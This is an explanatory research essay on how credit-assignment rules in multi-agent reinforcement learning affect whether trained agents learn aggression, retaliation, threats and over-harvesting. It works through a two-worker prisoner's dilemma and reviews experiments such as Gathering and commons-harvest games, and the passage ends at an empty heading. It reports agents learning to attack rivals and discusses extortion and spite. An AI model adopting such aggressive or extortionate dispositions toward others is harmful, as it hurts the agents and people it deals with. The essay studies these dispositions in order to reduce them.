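# How credit assignment in multi-agent training shapes learned aggression and retaliation

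## What is being credited, and what counts as aggression, retaliation and threat?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI agents at once in a shared environment. Each agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Since the agents act at the same time, most outcomes depend on all of them. The credit assignment problem is to determine how much of an outcome each agent, and each of its actions, caused. A credit rule is a formula for doing this, which turns joint outcomes into a separate training signal for each agent.

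Researchers have mostly studied credit rules in teams, where a common worry is the lazy agent that shares in a reward other agents earned. But the rule also affects how agents treat each other when their interests diverge. If hurting a rival increases the credit an agent receives, the agent will tend to learn to hurt rivals, and a different rule applied to the same events might teach it to leave them alone.

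In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) thought it unclear how multi-agent training would affect the prospects for cooperation among advanced AI systems. Clifton asked whether it would produce human-like bargaining, including costly punishment of those who seem to be acting unfairly. Clifton also asked whether ordinary adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that make a system misbehave, would uncover a propensity to make destructive threats, or whether that would need specialised techniques. Neither question mentions credit assignment, but the credit rule determines the training signal, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever that signal favours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still presented it only as a possibility that developers could reduce vengefulness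 and similar dispositions by changing the training data or the training process.

### Two workers and an attack

In a constructed example, two workers each earn 3, and either can attack the other. An attack costs the attacker 1 and takes 3 from the victim, of which the attacker gets 2 and 1 is lost. Attacking therefore leaves the attacker 1 better off and the victim 3 worse off, whether or not the victim also attacks. If both attack, each ends up with 3 − 1 − 3 + 2 = 1. The first number in each cell below is the pay of the worker whose choice labels the row.

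| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is called cooperation and attacking is called defection. The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) gives the defining order as T > R > P > S, which here is 4 > 3 > 1 > 0. A worker earns 1 more by attacking, whether its partner is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or violent (1 instead of 0). But if both attack, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would each earn if both were peaceful.

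The game is also a social dilemma, a wider class of games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. Clifton's formal test requires mutual cooperation (3) to beat mutual defection (1), being the only cooperator (0), and an even chance of being exploiter or exploited (2R > T + S, or 6 > 4). It also requires greed or fear to be positive. Greed is T − R, what an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is P − S, what it avoids losing by not cooperating with a defector. Both equal 1 here, so a worker has a reason to attack whether it expects its partner to cooperate or defect.

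Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use exactly these payoffs as their standard prisoner's dilemma, but they object that real dilemmas are rarely a single choice between two actions. An agent has to learn a course of behaviour, such as when to approach and when to fire, and it can cooperate to different degrees. Repetition also matters. When the end is uncertain, a player that cares enough about later rounds can do best by cooperating, because its partner has time to retaliate against an attack. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model plays thirty rounds of the dilemma against a fixed opponent without knowing how many there will be.

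### How agents learn together

The general setting is a Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. At each step, the environment is in some state and every agent picks an action. These actions make up the joint action. The state and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state and each agent's expected reward. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, typically a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Often the agent sees only part of the state.

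An agent learns to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards from now on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and small differences in it greatly change how much distant rewards count. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37% of its value, compared with less than 0.01% at 0.9.

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of learning algorithms, adjust the network so that actions which turned out well become more likely and actions which turned out badly become less so. "Well" needs a standard of comparison, because in a rich situation nearly every action brings a good return. The usual standard is the agent's own average. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the expected return from s when the agent follows its current policy. The advantage of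 the action is then

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and each update pushes the log-probability of the action up or down in proportion to its advantage. Suppose one worker attacks half the time, its partner attacks a fifth of the time, and they play a single round, each for its own pay. Attacking brings the first worker 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 on average, and holding back brings 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. Its current mix of the two brings 2.9. So attacking has an advantage of 0.5, holding back has one of −0.5, and the update makes the worker a little more violent.

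Because the partner is also learning, each agent's environment changes during training. In the simplest scheme, every agent is a naive learner, which means it learns as if the other agents were a fixed part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents this way. A common alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic, a second network that estimates Q or V, receives the observations and actions of all the agents, while each policy uses only what its own agent can see. After training, the agents act without the critic. Access to all the agents' observations and actions lets the critic estimate what would have followed if one agent had acted differently, which makes finer credit rules possible.

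### What a credit rule has to settle

The most visible choice is whose rewards count. A developer can train an agent on its own reward, on the group reward (the sum of everyone's payoffs) or on its relative reward (its own payoff minus the others'). In the two-worker game, the same attack changes the agent's training reward by +1, −2 or +4 respectively, compared with holding back.

A group reward does not show whose action earned it, as Du and colleagues point out, so an agent may get credit for a success it had no part in. Isolating one agent's contribution requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines this comparison in general form as the expected outcome of the actual action minus the expected outcome of a reference action taken in the same situation. The choice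 of reference can change the sign of the result. If one worker attacks a peaceful partner, the pair earns 4 in total. They would have earned 6 if the attacker had held back, which puts its contribution at −2. If it had stayed at home, its partner would have earned 3 alone, which puts its contribution at +1. Holding back still scores better than attacking under either reference, at 0 and +3 respectively. Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines are two established ways of making the comparison. Multi-agent credit assignment is still new for language models, and only four of the 56 core methods that Zhang catalogued up to July 2026 were multi-agent.

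A credit rule also determines how far into the future an action's effects are credited, partly through the discount factor. If punishing an attacker lowers an agent's reward now and raises it only once the attacker behaves better, an agent with a short horizon learns from the immediate loss but not the later gain. Opponent shaping also credits an agent for how its actions change what its partner later learns to do, which naive learning does not. Du and colleagues draw a related distinction between "other-regarding" methods, in which agents care about the welfare of others, and "other-influence" methods, in which agents consider how their actions will affect others' future behaviour.

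Credit for future rewards and credit for influencing a partner's learning can overlap. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) adapt to a partner within a single episode, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. When a partner adapts this quickly, an agent's ordinary return over the episode already includes the effect of changing the partner's behaviour.

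### Telling one kind of harm from another

Aggression is an action that harms another agent without prior provocation. Experimenters have often measured it by counting attacks. In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam, and two hits remove the target from play for a while. Leibo and colleagues measure aggressiveness as the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) likewise defines "individual aggressiveness" in Harvest, another apple-collecting game, as the number of times an agent fires in an episode. But the paper also describes firing as a punishment action, which reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. A high count might therefore come from unprovoked attacks, or from agents punishing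 each other for depleting the apples.

Suppose the two workers play 100 rounds. Worker A attacks in rounds 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, regardless of what B does. Worker B plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates first and then copies A's last move, so it attacks in rounds 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 96. Both attack ten times. Both also earn 280, because after every round in which A gets 4 and B gets nothing, B gets 4 and A gets nothing. We can tell the aggressor from the retaliator by the order of events, but not by the number of attacks or the rewards.

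Retaliation is harm done in response to another agent's harmful or uncooperative act, and Fontana and colleagues' measures depend on who defected first. A player's "troublemaking" score is the share of its opportunities for unprovoked defection that it takes. Its "retaliatory" score is the share of the opponent's unprovoked defections that it immediately answers by defecting. Worker A makes ten unprovoked attacks and never retaliates, while Worker B attacks only in response to each of A's ten.

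*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses a looser test, which counts any defection in the round after the opponent defected as retaliation. An agent that defects in every round would get a perfect score on this test, so the score means little unless it is compared with how often the agent defects after its opponent cooperated. Both tests also cover only the round right after a defection, so they would miss later retaliation.

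A threat is harder to observe, because it is a policy and not an event: a policy of harming another agent unless it complies with a demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios* breaks the simplest case into three moves. The threatener makes a threat or does not, the target gives in or refuses, and the threatener follows through or does not. When a threat works, the target gives in, no harm follows, and a log of attacks stays empty. Nor does the wording settle the matter: Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, argues that conditional, categorical and covert verbal threats all share an underlying conditional structure. An observer has to test the condition itself, by making the target comply in some trials and refuse in others and comparing how often harm follows. (There is a looser use of the word, which *Credible Threats* (2025) sets apart, for any available choice that would hurt another player.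 Both workers are under threat in that sense from the start, but this is a fact about the game and not about what either has learned.)

A policy is extortionate if the other agent's best response to it gives the extorter the larger share of the gains. To test for this, an experimenter can freeze the policy, train a fresh partner against it, and measure how the two divide their earnings. The result depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. Suppose one worker takes 1 from the other each round in return for not attacking, so that they earn 4 and 2. Compared with mutual peace, where each earns 3, the other worker has lost 1. Compared with mutual attack, where each earns 1, they have gained 3 and 1, and the arrangement looks like a lopsided trade. The Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* makes the general point that the label depends on which outcome one takes as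 the default, and that the parties themselves often disagree about it.

The post also lists payoff conditions. For a true threat, giving in must leave the target worse off than the default, and following through must leave the threatener worse off than either the default or backing down. Extortion also requires that following through leave the target worse off than the default. With peace as the default, the two-worker game fails the condition on the threatener, because attacking a peaceful partner yields 4 and peace yields only 3. An attack after a refused demand could therefore be a threat carried out or simply an attack for profit. Changing the game so that the attacker loses 1, destroys 3 of the target's payoff and keeps nothing removes this ambiguity. Following through then leaves the attacker with 2 and the target with 0, while giving in still leaves the attacker with 4 and the target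 with 2, so every condition holds.

The altered game also offers a rough test for spite, which is valuing another agent's loss for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, distinguishes vengeful agents, which intrinsically value harming those they perceive to have wronged them, from agents that punish for instrumental reasons. In an early round the two may behave alike. In a round that both workers know is the last, deterrence has no purpose, so a worker that still gives up 1 to destroy 3 may be spiteful. If it does so only to a partner that attacked it earlier, it may be vengeful. Neither behavior is conclusive, because a network that learned to retaliate where it was beneficial may simply carry the response over to a round where it isn't. The paper says researchers still need to develop good tests for spite.

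Conflict avoidance means holding back, or keeping out of reach, when an attack is available and would benefit the attacker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" for any outcome, in a game of partly shared interests, that some other outcome could improve on for one agent without hurting another. Mutual attack fits this definition, but a one-sided attack does not, because any other outcome of the two-worker game that helped the victim would leave the attacker worse off. A measure of conflict based on this definition would therefore miss one-sided attacks, which are the plainest case of aggression.

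Counting peaceful moments is no more informative than counting attacks. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) introduced a "Peace" metric, the average number of steps that agents spend untagged (not knocked out by a beam). Agents can score well on it because they learned restraint, because they never learned to aim, or because each deters the other. Suppose both workers play grim trigger, holding back until the other attacks and then attacking forever. Attacking earns 4 once and 1 per round afterwards, while keeping the peace earns 3 per round, so peace gives a higher discounted return whenever γ is above 1/3. Two such workers never attack, and their record is identical to that of two workers that never learned how to attack. Macé and colleagues warn that if agents never have occasion to use a harsh punishment, training does not select against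 it, however excessive it is.

Introducing an aggressor is one way to tell these cases apart. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a territory game in which eight agents from the population under test meet one outsider that trained among extremely aggressive agents. A population that can still defend itself should do much better than one that divides the land just as fairly but has lost that ability. Grim-trigger workers would retaliate against such an outsider in the next round, while workers that never learned to attack would keep losing 3 each time it attacked.

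## Do agents credited only with their own rewards learn to attack?

Under own reward, the simplest credit rule, what happens to the other agents matters only if it changes an agent's own payoff. In the two-worker game the rule favours attack. If a worker attacks with probability p and its partner attacks with probability q, the worker's expected pay for a round is

V = 3 + p − 3q

The worker's reward rises by 1 per unit increase in p, whatever q is, so each policy-gradient update raises p. The partner's reward is 3 + q − 3p, so its updates raise q for the same reason. Two workers that each attack a fifth of the time receive 2.6 each per round. They receive 2 each if both attack half the time, and 1 each if both always attack. Each update improves a worker's reward against its partner's current policy, but both workers end up with a third of the reward they would receive if neither attacked.

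The −3q term has the larger effect, but it depends on the partner's policy, which the worker's action does not change within the round. If both workers raised their attack rates together, each would lose 2 per unit of increase, but neither learner's gradient includes this joint change.

The worker doesn't find this out later either. Suppose the partner's attack rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between two updates. The worker's reward for attacking falls from 3.4 to 2.2, and its reward for holding back falls from 2.4 to 1.2. Attacking still brings 1 more than holding back, so its advantage is unchanged. The worker's average reward has fallen, but the advantage compares each action with that average, so the loss cancels out.

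In single rounds the partner would have learned to attack anyway. In a repeated game where it remembers the last move, being attacked can also teach it to attack, because holding back against a persistent attacker earns 0 and hitting back earns 1. But the partner's policy changes only at its next update, and by then the first worker has already received credit for its attack. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) makes the general point that part of an action's true return comes from what the other agents learn from it. A learner can value that part only if the consequences appear in its own recorded experience.

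Their experiments used the same payoffs as the two-worker game. Pairs of Q-learners, which estimate a value for each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, learned to defect every time, and so did a larger population whose members met at random. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), independent policy-gradient learners also ended in mutual defection in all 25 runs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, after brief spikes of cooperation while their policies were still close to random.

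The drift is not inevitable. When Anastassacos and colleagues let agents choose their partners after seeing everyone's last move, most encounters became cooperative after about 15,000 episodes, and most agents played something like tit-for-tat. The agents still trained only on their own payoffs, but a defector lost partners within the same episode, so the experience it learned from included the resulting loss.

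Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive the exact condition under which an agent's own reward pushes it towards cooperation, for players that respond only to their partner's last move. Let r be the partner's probability of cooperating after cooperation minus its probability after defection. If cooperating lowers an agent's reward by c and raises its partner's by b, the agent is pushed towards cooperation when r is above c/b and towards defection when r is below c/b. In the two-worker game, holding back lowers a worker's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so the threshold is 1/3. An untrained partner responds more or less at random, so its r is near zero, well below the threshold.

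Wolfe and Plotkin then simulated 2,500 selfish learners with random starting strategies and a threshold of 1/2. When all of them learned at the same speed, the population ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. In both cases the agents first stopped forgiving defection. But where speeds varied, the slow learners were still returning cooperation at that point, and there were enough of them to make cooperation advantageous. Mutual attack is therefore the expected result for a pair of naive learners or a population whose members all learn at the same speed, but learning only from one's own reward does not guarantee it.

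### Gathering and Wolfpack

Attacking takes no skill in the two-worker game, but in Gathering an agent has to find its rival, line up a shot and hit it twice. Leibo and colleagues gave no reward for any of this. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and apples regrow after a fixed delay. An agent that is hit twice loses no points but cannot collect apples until it returns, so the shooter gains only some time alone with the apples.

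Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action from the squares in view. The agents trained for 40 million steps while Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples regrew and how long a tag kept its target out of play. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or tagged agents stayed out longer. These differences emerged early and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

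Abundance weakens the motive because an agent with more apples than it can pick gains nothing from having them to itself. A longer removal strengthens the motive because it gives the shooter a longer monopoly. Leibo and colleagues describe a long removal as a large loss from conflict, but it is the target that suffers this loss.

Leibo and colleagues played peaceful policies, trained where apples were plentiful, against aggressive policies, trained where apples were scarce, to see what kind of game the agents were in. When the average scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An agent could get all the apples by removing a peaceful rival. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none. Gathering therefore reproduces the greed and fear of the two-worker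 table, although its rules assign no payoff to attacking.

In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a third. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone. With a larger group bonus or a wider radius, the agents hunted together more, either by meeting first and then hunting or by finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf. A lone wolf harms its partner only by leaving it out, so Wolfpack is better evidence about cooperation than about aggression. The wolves also trained on their own rewards, but the game already rewards both of them for a joint catch.

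Leibo and colleagues next varied the agents themselves.

| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Hunting alone in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

The discount factor matters in Gathering because firing takes time now and brings apples later. If an agent gives up one apple to line up a shot and gains two extra apples 25 steps later, those two are worth 1.56 apples at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.14 at 0.9, so only the more patient agent has a reason to shoot. Patience favours peace between grim-trigger workers, because an attack there leads to later punishment rather than more apples. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that a reported cooperation rate reflects the discount factor and the architecture at least as much as the learning algorithm.

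A larger store of experience gave each agent more examples of the other's behaviour. In Gathering, this helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim. In Wolfpack, it gave the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in the apple-gathering game but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In each game, the larger network was better able to learn the harder skill, and that skill could earn more reward. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track and target it. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter only has to chase the prey, while a cooperative one must also keep track of its partner. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that agents with the larger network tagged more at every level of scarcity.

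This is weak evidence that more capable agents are more aggressive. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, small enough that aiming was hard to learn. For agents that learn both skills easily, the payoffs presumably matter more than the difficulty of learning.

### When attacks protected the resource

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* used a commons game in which the apples can die out. The chance per step that an apple regrows at an empty spot is 10% with more than four apples within two squares, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A beam hit removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty for either side. The agents were deep Q-networks, each rewarded only for the apples it collected.

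A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases, which the paper calls naivety, tragedy and maturity. For roughly the first 900 episodes, agents got better at finding apples and learned not to tag each other because they saw no benefit from it. Peace rose, but sustainability was already falling. Then the agents became so efficient that they wiped out the apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

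Recovery began around episode 1,500, as agents learned to attack each other. They discovered that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually began doing it when apples were more abundant too. Peace declined steadily while total harvest and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels. Because some agents were always out of play, fewer were harvesting at once and the apples had time to regrow. When the experimenters disabled the tagging beam, the groups ended up far less sustainable and often emptied the map before the episode finished.

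In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to hold a small territory, drive others out and harvest sustainably inside it. It collected more than the other eleven, which depleted the rest of the map. When every agent had a beam, inequality depended on the walls. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude others could take most of the apples for a long time. If one region was also richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. The first learner had no such advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

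Attacks protected the resource under fairly specific conditions, where there were too many harvesters for the stock, regrowth depended on leaving apples in place, and each tag removed a harvester for a while. Gathering has no stock to protect. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses it as a test game, describes attacks there as wasting time and reducing total welfare.

Even in the commons game, agents credited only with their own rewards attacked more than was good for the group. Late in training, a policy that tagged other agents earned more than one that did not, however many others tagged, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. Average returns were highest when seven agents did not tag. Any conservation of apples was a by-product of agents clearing rivals away from their own apples.

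### The commons game since 2025

Newer experiments confirm the collapse more clearly than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both in a single run with deep Q-networks. They then trained agents, again with only their own rewards, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method. These agents consistently over-harvested and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried, however long they trained.

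Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO's reliance on recent experience may be the cause. Once every agent is stripping the map, a PPO learner has data only from stripped maps, while a deep Q-network can still learn from stored older episodes. Whatever the cause, two algorithms using the same credit rule in the same game produced different long-run behaviour.

Reward also declined without recovering in other experiments. Gao and Ventresca trained five PPO agents independently in Harvest, a version of the commons game, and each agent's reward followed the same decaying path. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the collective reward of two baseline methods in Harvest peaked, then fell and stayed well below the peak, with hardly any apples left at the end of an episode.

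Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *SocialJax*, covering nine games, three of them versions of Harvest. PPO agents trained on their own rewards earned average returns of 67 to 71 in the Harvest games and left about one or two apples on the map. Agents trained on a common reward earned 420 on the open map, which shows that much higher returns were possible there. Guo and colleagues counted the remaining apples but not beam hits, so their figures show overuse of the resource but not how often agents attacked.

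They also found that the incentives in Harvest differ from those of the two-worker game, where an agent benefits from attacking whatever its partner does. In Harvest, an agent does better by holding back if all the others do, but by grabbing apples if some of the others grab them. On the open map, a single greedy agent could badly hurt everyone by taking the last apple in each patch. When the map was split into two rooms, it took more than one greedy agent to do that much harm.

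When resources are scarce, agents that learn individually can also harm the group even if none of them can attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), AI agents each decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. When the resource was scarce, letting the agents learn individually made dangerous overloads more common. A drop in group welfare is therefore poor evidence of aggression unless the experimenters also measured attacks.

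### Is removing a competitor aggression?

"Aggression" may be too strong a word for this behaviour. In Gathering and the original commons game, agents only sent a competitor out of play for a short time, and the competitor lost no points. Leibo and colleagues' firing rate also counts missed shots and return fire. Random exploration raises it slightly, since an agent that picks one of eight actions at random on 10% of its steps will fire by accident about once in 80 steps. The experiments show that agents can learn from their own rewards to use the beam against rivals, but the firing rate does not measure how much of this was unprovoked.

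Still, a tag does harm its target, which loses the apples it would have collected. Agents fired less when apples were plentiful, which suggests that this harm was a means to an end. If they had valued a rival's loss for its own sake, they would still have had a reason to fire. Leibo and colleagues compare them to "homo economicus", the self-interested rational agent of economic theory. In the altered two-worker game, where the attacker keeps nothing, attacking lowers the worker's own reward by 1 whatever the partner does, so training on its own reward in single rounds should teach the worker to stop.

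The pattern also holds where attacks are lethal. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) varied the strength of attacks, though not the credit rule, in a large simulated ocean. At full strength, one attack killed any agent in range. Halving the damage made attacks much rarer and less often fatal, and agents spent more time foraging. Halving it again had little further effect.

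An agent's own reward also doesn't directly depend on how badly its attack hurts the victim. If a hit in Gao and Ventresca's version of Harvest reduced the target's reward by 5 or 500 instead of 50, the direct effect on the shooter's reward would be the same. Similarly, if an attack in the two-worker game reduced the victim's reward by 30 while the attacker's gain stayed at 1, the −3q in the formula would become −30q, but the p term, which each worker learns from, would not change.

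## Does crediting agents with the group's reward prevent aggression?

An agent that trains only on its own reward learns nothing from its victim's loss. A developer can change this by adding part of the other agent's reward to the training signal:

training reward = own reward + w × other's reward

In the two-worker game, an attack raises the attacker's reward by 1 and lowers the victim's by 3, so it changes the attacker's training reward by

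1 − 3w

The table gives one worker's training reward in each situation. Attacking raises that reward by 1 under own reward (w = 0) and lowers it by 2 under group reward (w = 1). The gain and loss cancel at w = 1/3, and above that weight each update makes the worker less likely to attack.

| Weight w | Holds back, partner peaceful | Attacks, partner peaceful | Holds back, partner attacks | Attacks, partner attacks |
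|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An agent gains the same amount by attacking whether or not its partner attacks, so greed and fear disappear at the same weight. This threshold is the same as Wolfe and Plotkin's for selfish learners, but here the credit rule itself makes holding back worthwhile, whether or not the partner reciprocates.

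The severity of the harm now matters too. If an attack cost the victim 30 instead of 3, its effect on the training reward would be 1 − 30w, and a weight of just over 1/30 would discourage it.

A group reward discourages an attack only if the victim loses more than the attacker gains. If the attacker gained 4 and the victim lost 3, the attack would raise the group reward by 1 and training would favour it. Training on the group's reward could similarly preserve some tagging in the commons game, where average returns were highest when only some agents tagged.

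### How much reward agents must share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out the smallest amount of reward sharing that removes a social dilemma. In their basic scheme, each player keeps a fraction of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They consider the dilemma resolved only if the choice that is best for the group is also best for each player, whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma with the two-worker payoffs, this requires players to keep at most 3/4 of their rewards. At that limit, each worker gets 3/4 of its own reward and 1/4 of its partner's, so it gives its partner's reward a third as much weight as its own, which is again w = 1/3.

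Their scheme moves actual payoffs between players, whereas a weighted training signal changes only what an agent learns from. Self-interested workers could agree to this transfer, since each would get 3 instead of 1. Players might not agree in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. As Willis and colleagues point out, a player who expects the other to back down has no reason to give anything away. A developer who sets the credit rule for all the agents does not need their agreement.

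With more players, each must give away more of its reward to remove the incentive to attack. Suppose an attack gains the attacker 1 and reduces the others' rewards by 3 in total, split equally. Three players can then each keep at most 3/5 of their rewards, and ten players at most 1/4. In both cases, each player weights every other player's reward 1/3 as much as its own. If each player can harm only one other, everyone can keep 3/4, however large the group, by giving the remaining quarter to the one player that could attack them.

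These results assume players that always choose their best action. To measure the threshold in agents that learn, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven PPO agents in each of two games: Commons Harvest, a version of the commons game, and Clean Up, in which apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The agents first trained on their own rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four harvested sustainably, but groups of five or more stripped the map. The researchers then increased reward sharing step by step, starting from these selfish policies.

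In Commons Harvest, total reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540, the highest average, when they kept 29% (w = 0.4 for each other agent). In Clean Up, total reward was highest when agents kept 25% (w = 0.5).

In further runs, which started from agents that had trained alone, agents did better in both games at these intermediate settings than under a full group reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger personal stake makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions matter. Even under the full group reward, seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than one agent did alone.

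Willis and colleagues did not measure attacks, so their results are better evidence about overuse of a resource than about aggression.

### When the motive is fear

Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but foraging is safe and a player that hunts alone gets hurt. A player may therefore forage out of fear that the other won't hunt, but not out of greed. Similar fear can lead to a pre-emptive attack when both sides prefer peace but don't trust each other.

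In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that in two-player stag hunts, making either player give more weight to its partner's reward widens the range of starting expectations from which both end up hunting. For example, suppose hunting together gives each agent a reward of 2, foraging always gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability at least 3/4. An agent that weighs both rewards equally should hunt at any probability above 3/8, because it also counts the harm to a partner it leaves to hunt alone.

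In their policy-gradient simulations, making one agent of a pair prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In groups of five, the effect depended on who interacted with whom. When four agents each interacted only with a fifth, making that central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five hunted. When every agent interacted with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort by any agent determined the success of a joint project, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents.

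They also tested agents that had to learn behaviour over many steps. In Escalation, two agents earn a point for each step they take together, but if one breaks off, the other pays a penalty that grows with the length of the streak. Prosocial training improved coordination, while larger penalties reduced it. Breaking off harms the partner, but it's a defensive move that takes no reward from them. So these experiments support using shared credit to counter mutual distrust, but they didn't test whether it restrains agents that profit from attacking.

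### Altruism, attacks and free-riding

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 agents, playing five at a time, in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a commons game whose apples grow in separate patches. Agents in both games could attack each other with a beam. The shooter lost 1 point and the agent it hit lost 50.

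Instead of a fixed weight w, McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target for how rewards should be split between itself and the average of the others. The agent lost reward when the actual split differed from that target. They express the target as an angle: 0° for everything to itself, 45° for an equal split, and 90° for everything to the others. Under this formula, a 0° agent loses a little reward when others earn anything, so it isn't quite the same as an agent trained only on its own reward.

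The 0° populations fired so often early in training that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop, because being in a group that fired a lot lowered their returns and firing brought no immediate gain. But they continued to deplete the apples and neglect the river. Altruism was therefore not needed to end the early firing, but it did change how well the agents managed the resource, as the average total returns and equality scores show. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

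| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° agents did little better than the selfish ones, perhaps because an equal split satisfies their target even when everyone earns almost nothing. The uniformly altruistic populations earned much more, but very unequally. Most agents worked for others' benefit, while a few specialised in collecting apples. Populations with mixed targets avoided much of this inequality and also earned the most in Cleanup.

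In one mixed population for each game, McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept further away from other agents and cleaned more of the river. Keeping away isn't necessarily conflict avoidance, since in HarvestPatch it also prevents agents from crowding into one patch and stripping it.

Free-riding is a more general problem with group rewards. If every agent's reward varies randomly and independently by the same amount, the sum of 100 rewards varies ten times as much as a single reward. One agent's action has no larger effect on the sum than on a single reward, so the effect is harder to detect. An idle agent may therefore get little evidence from its training signal that it could have added to the total. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial rewards can slow learning by making the signal noisier.

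An agent that collects nothing may still be contributing, however. With reward sharing in Clean Up, one of Willis and colleagues' agents cleaned full-time and picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, note that successful policies in this kind of game often show a clear division of labour. They propose letting agents learn how much reward to share and with whom, rather than using one fixed weight.

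### Partners that go on attacking

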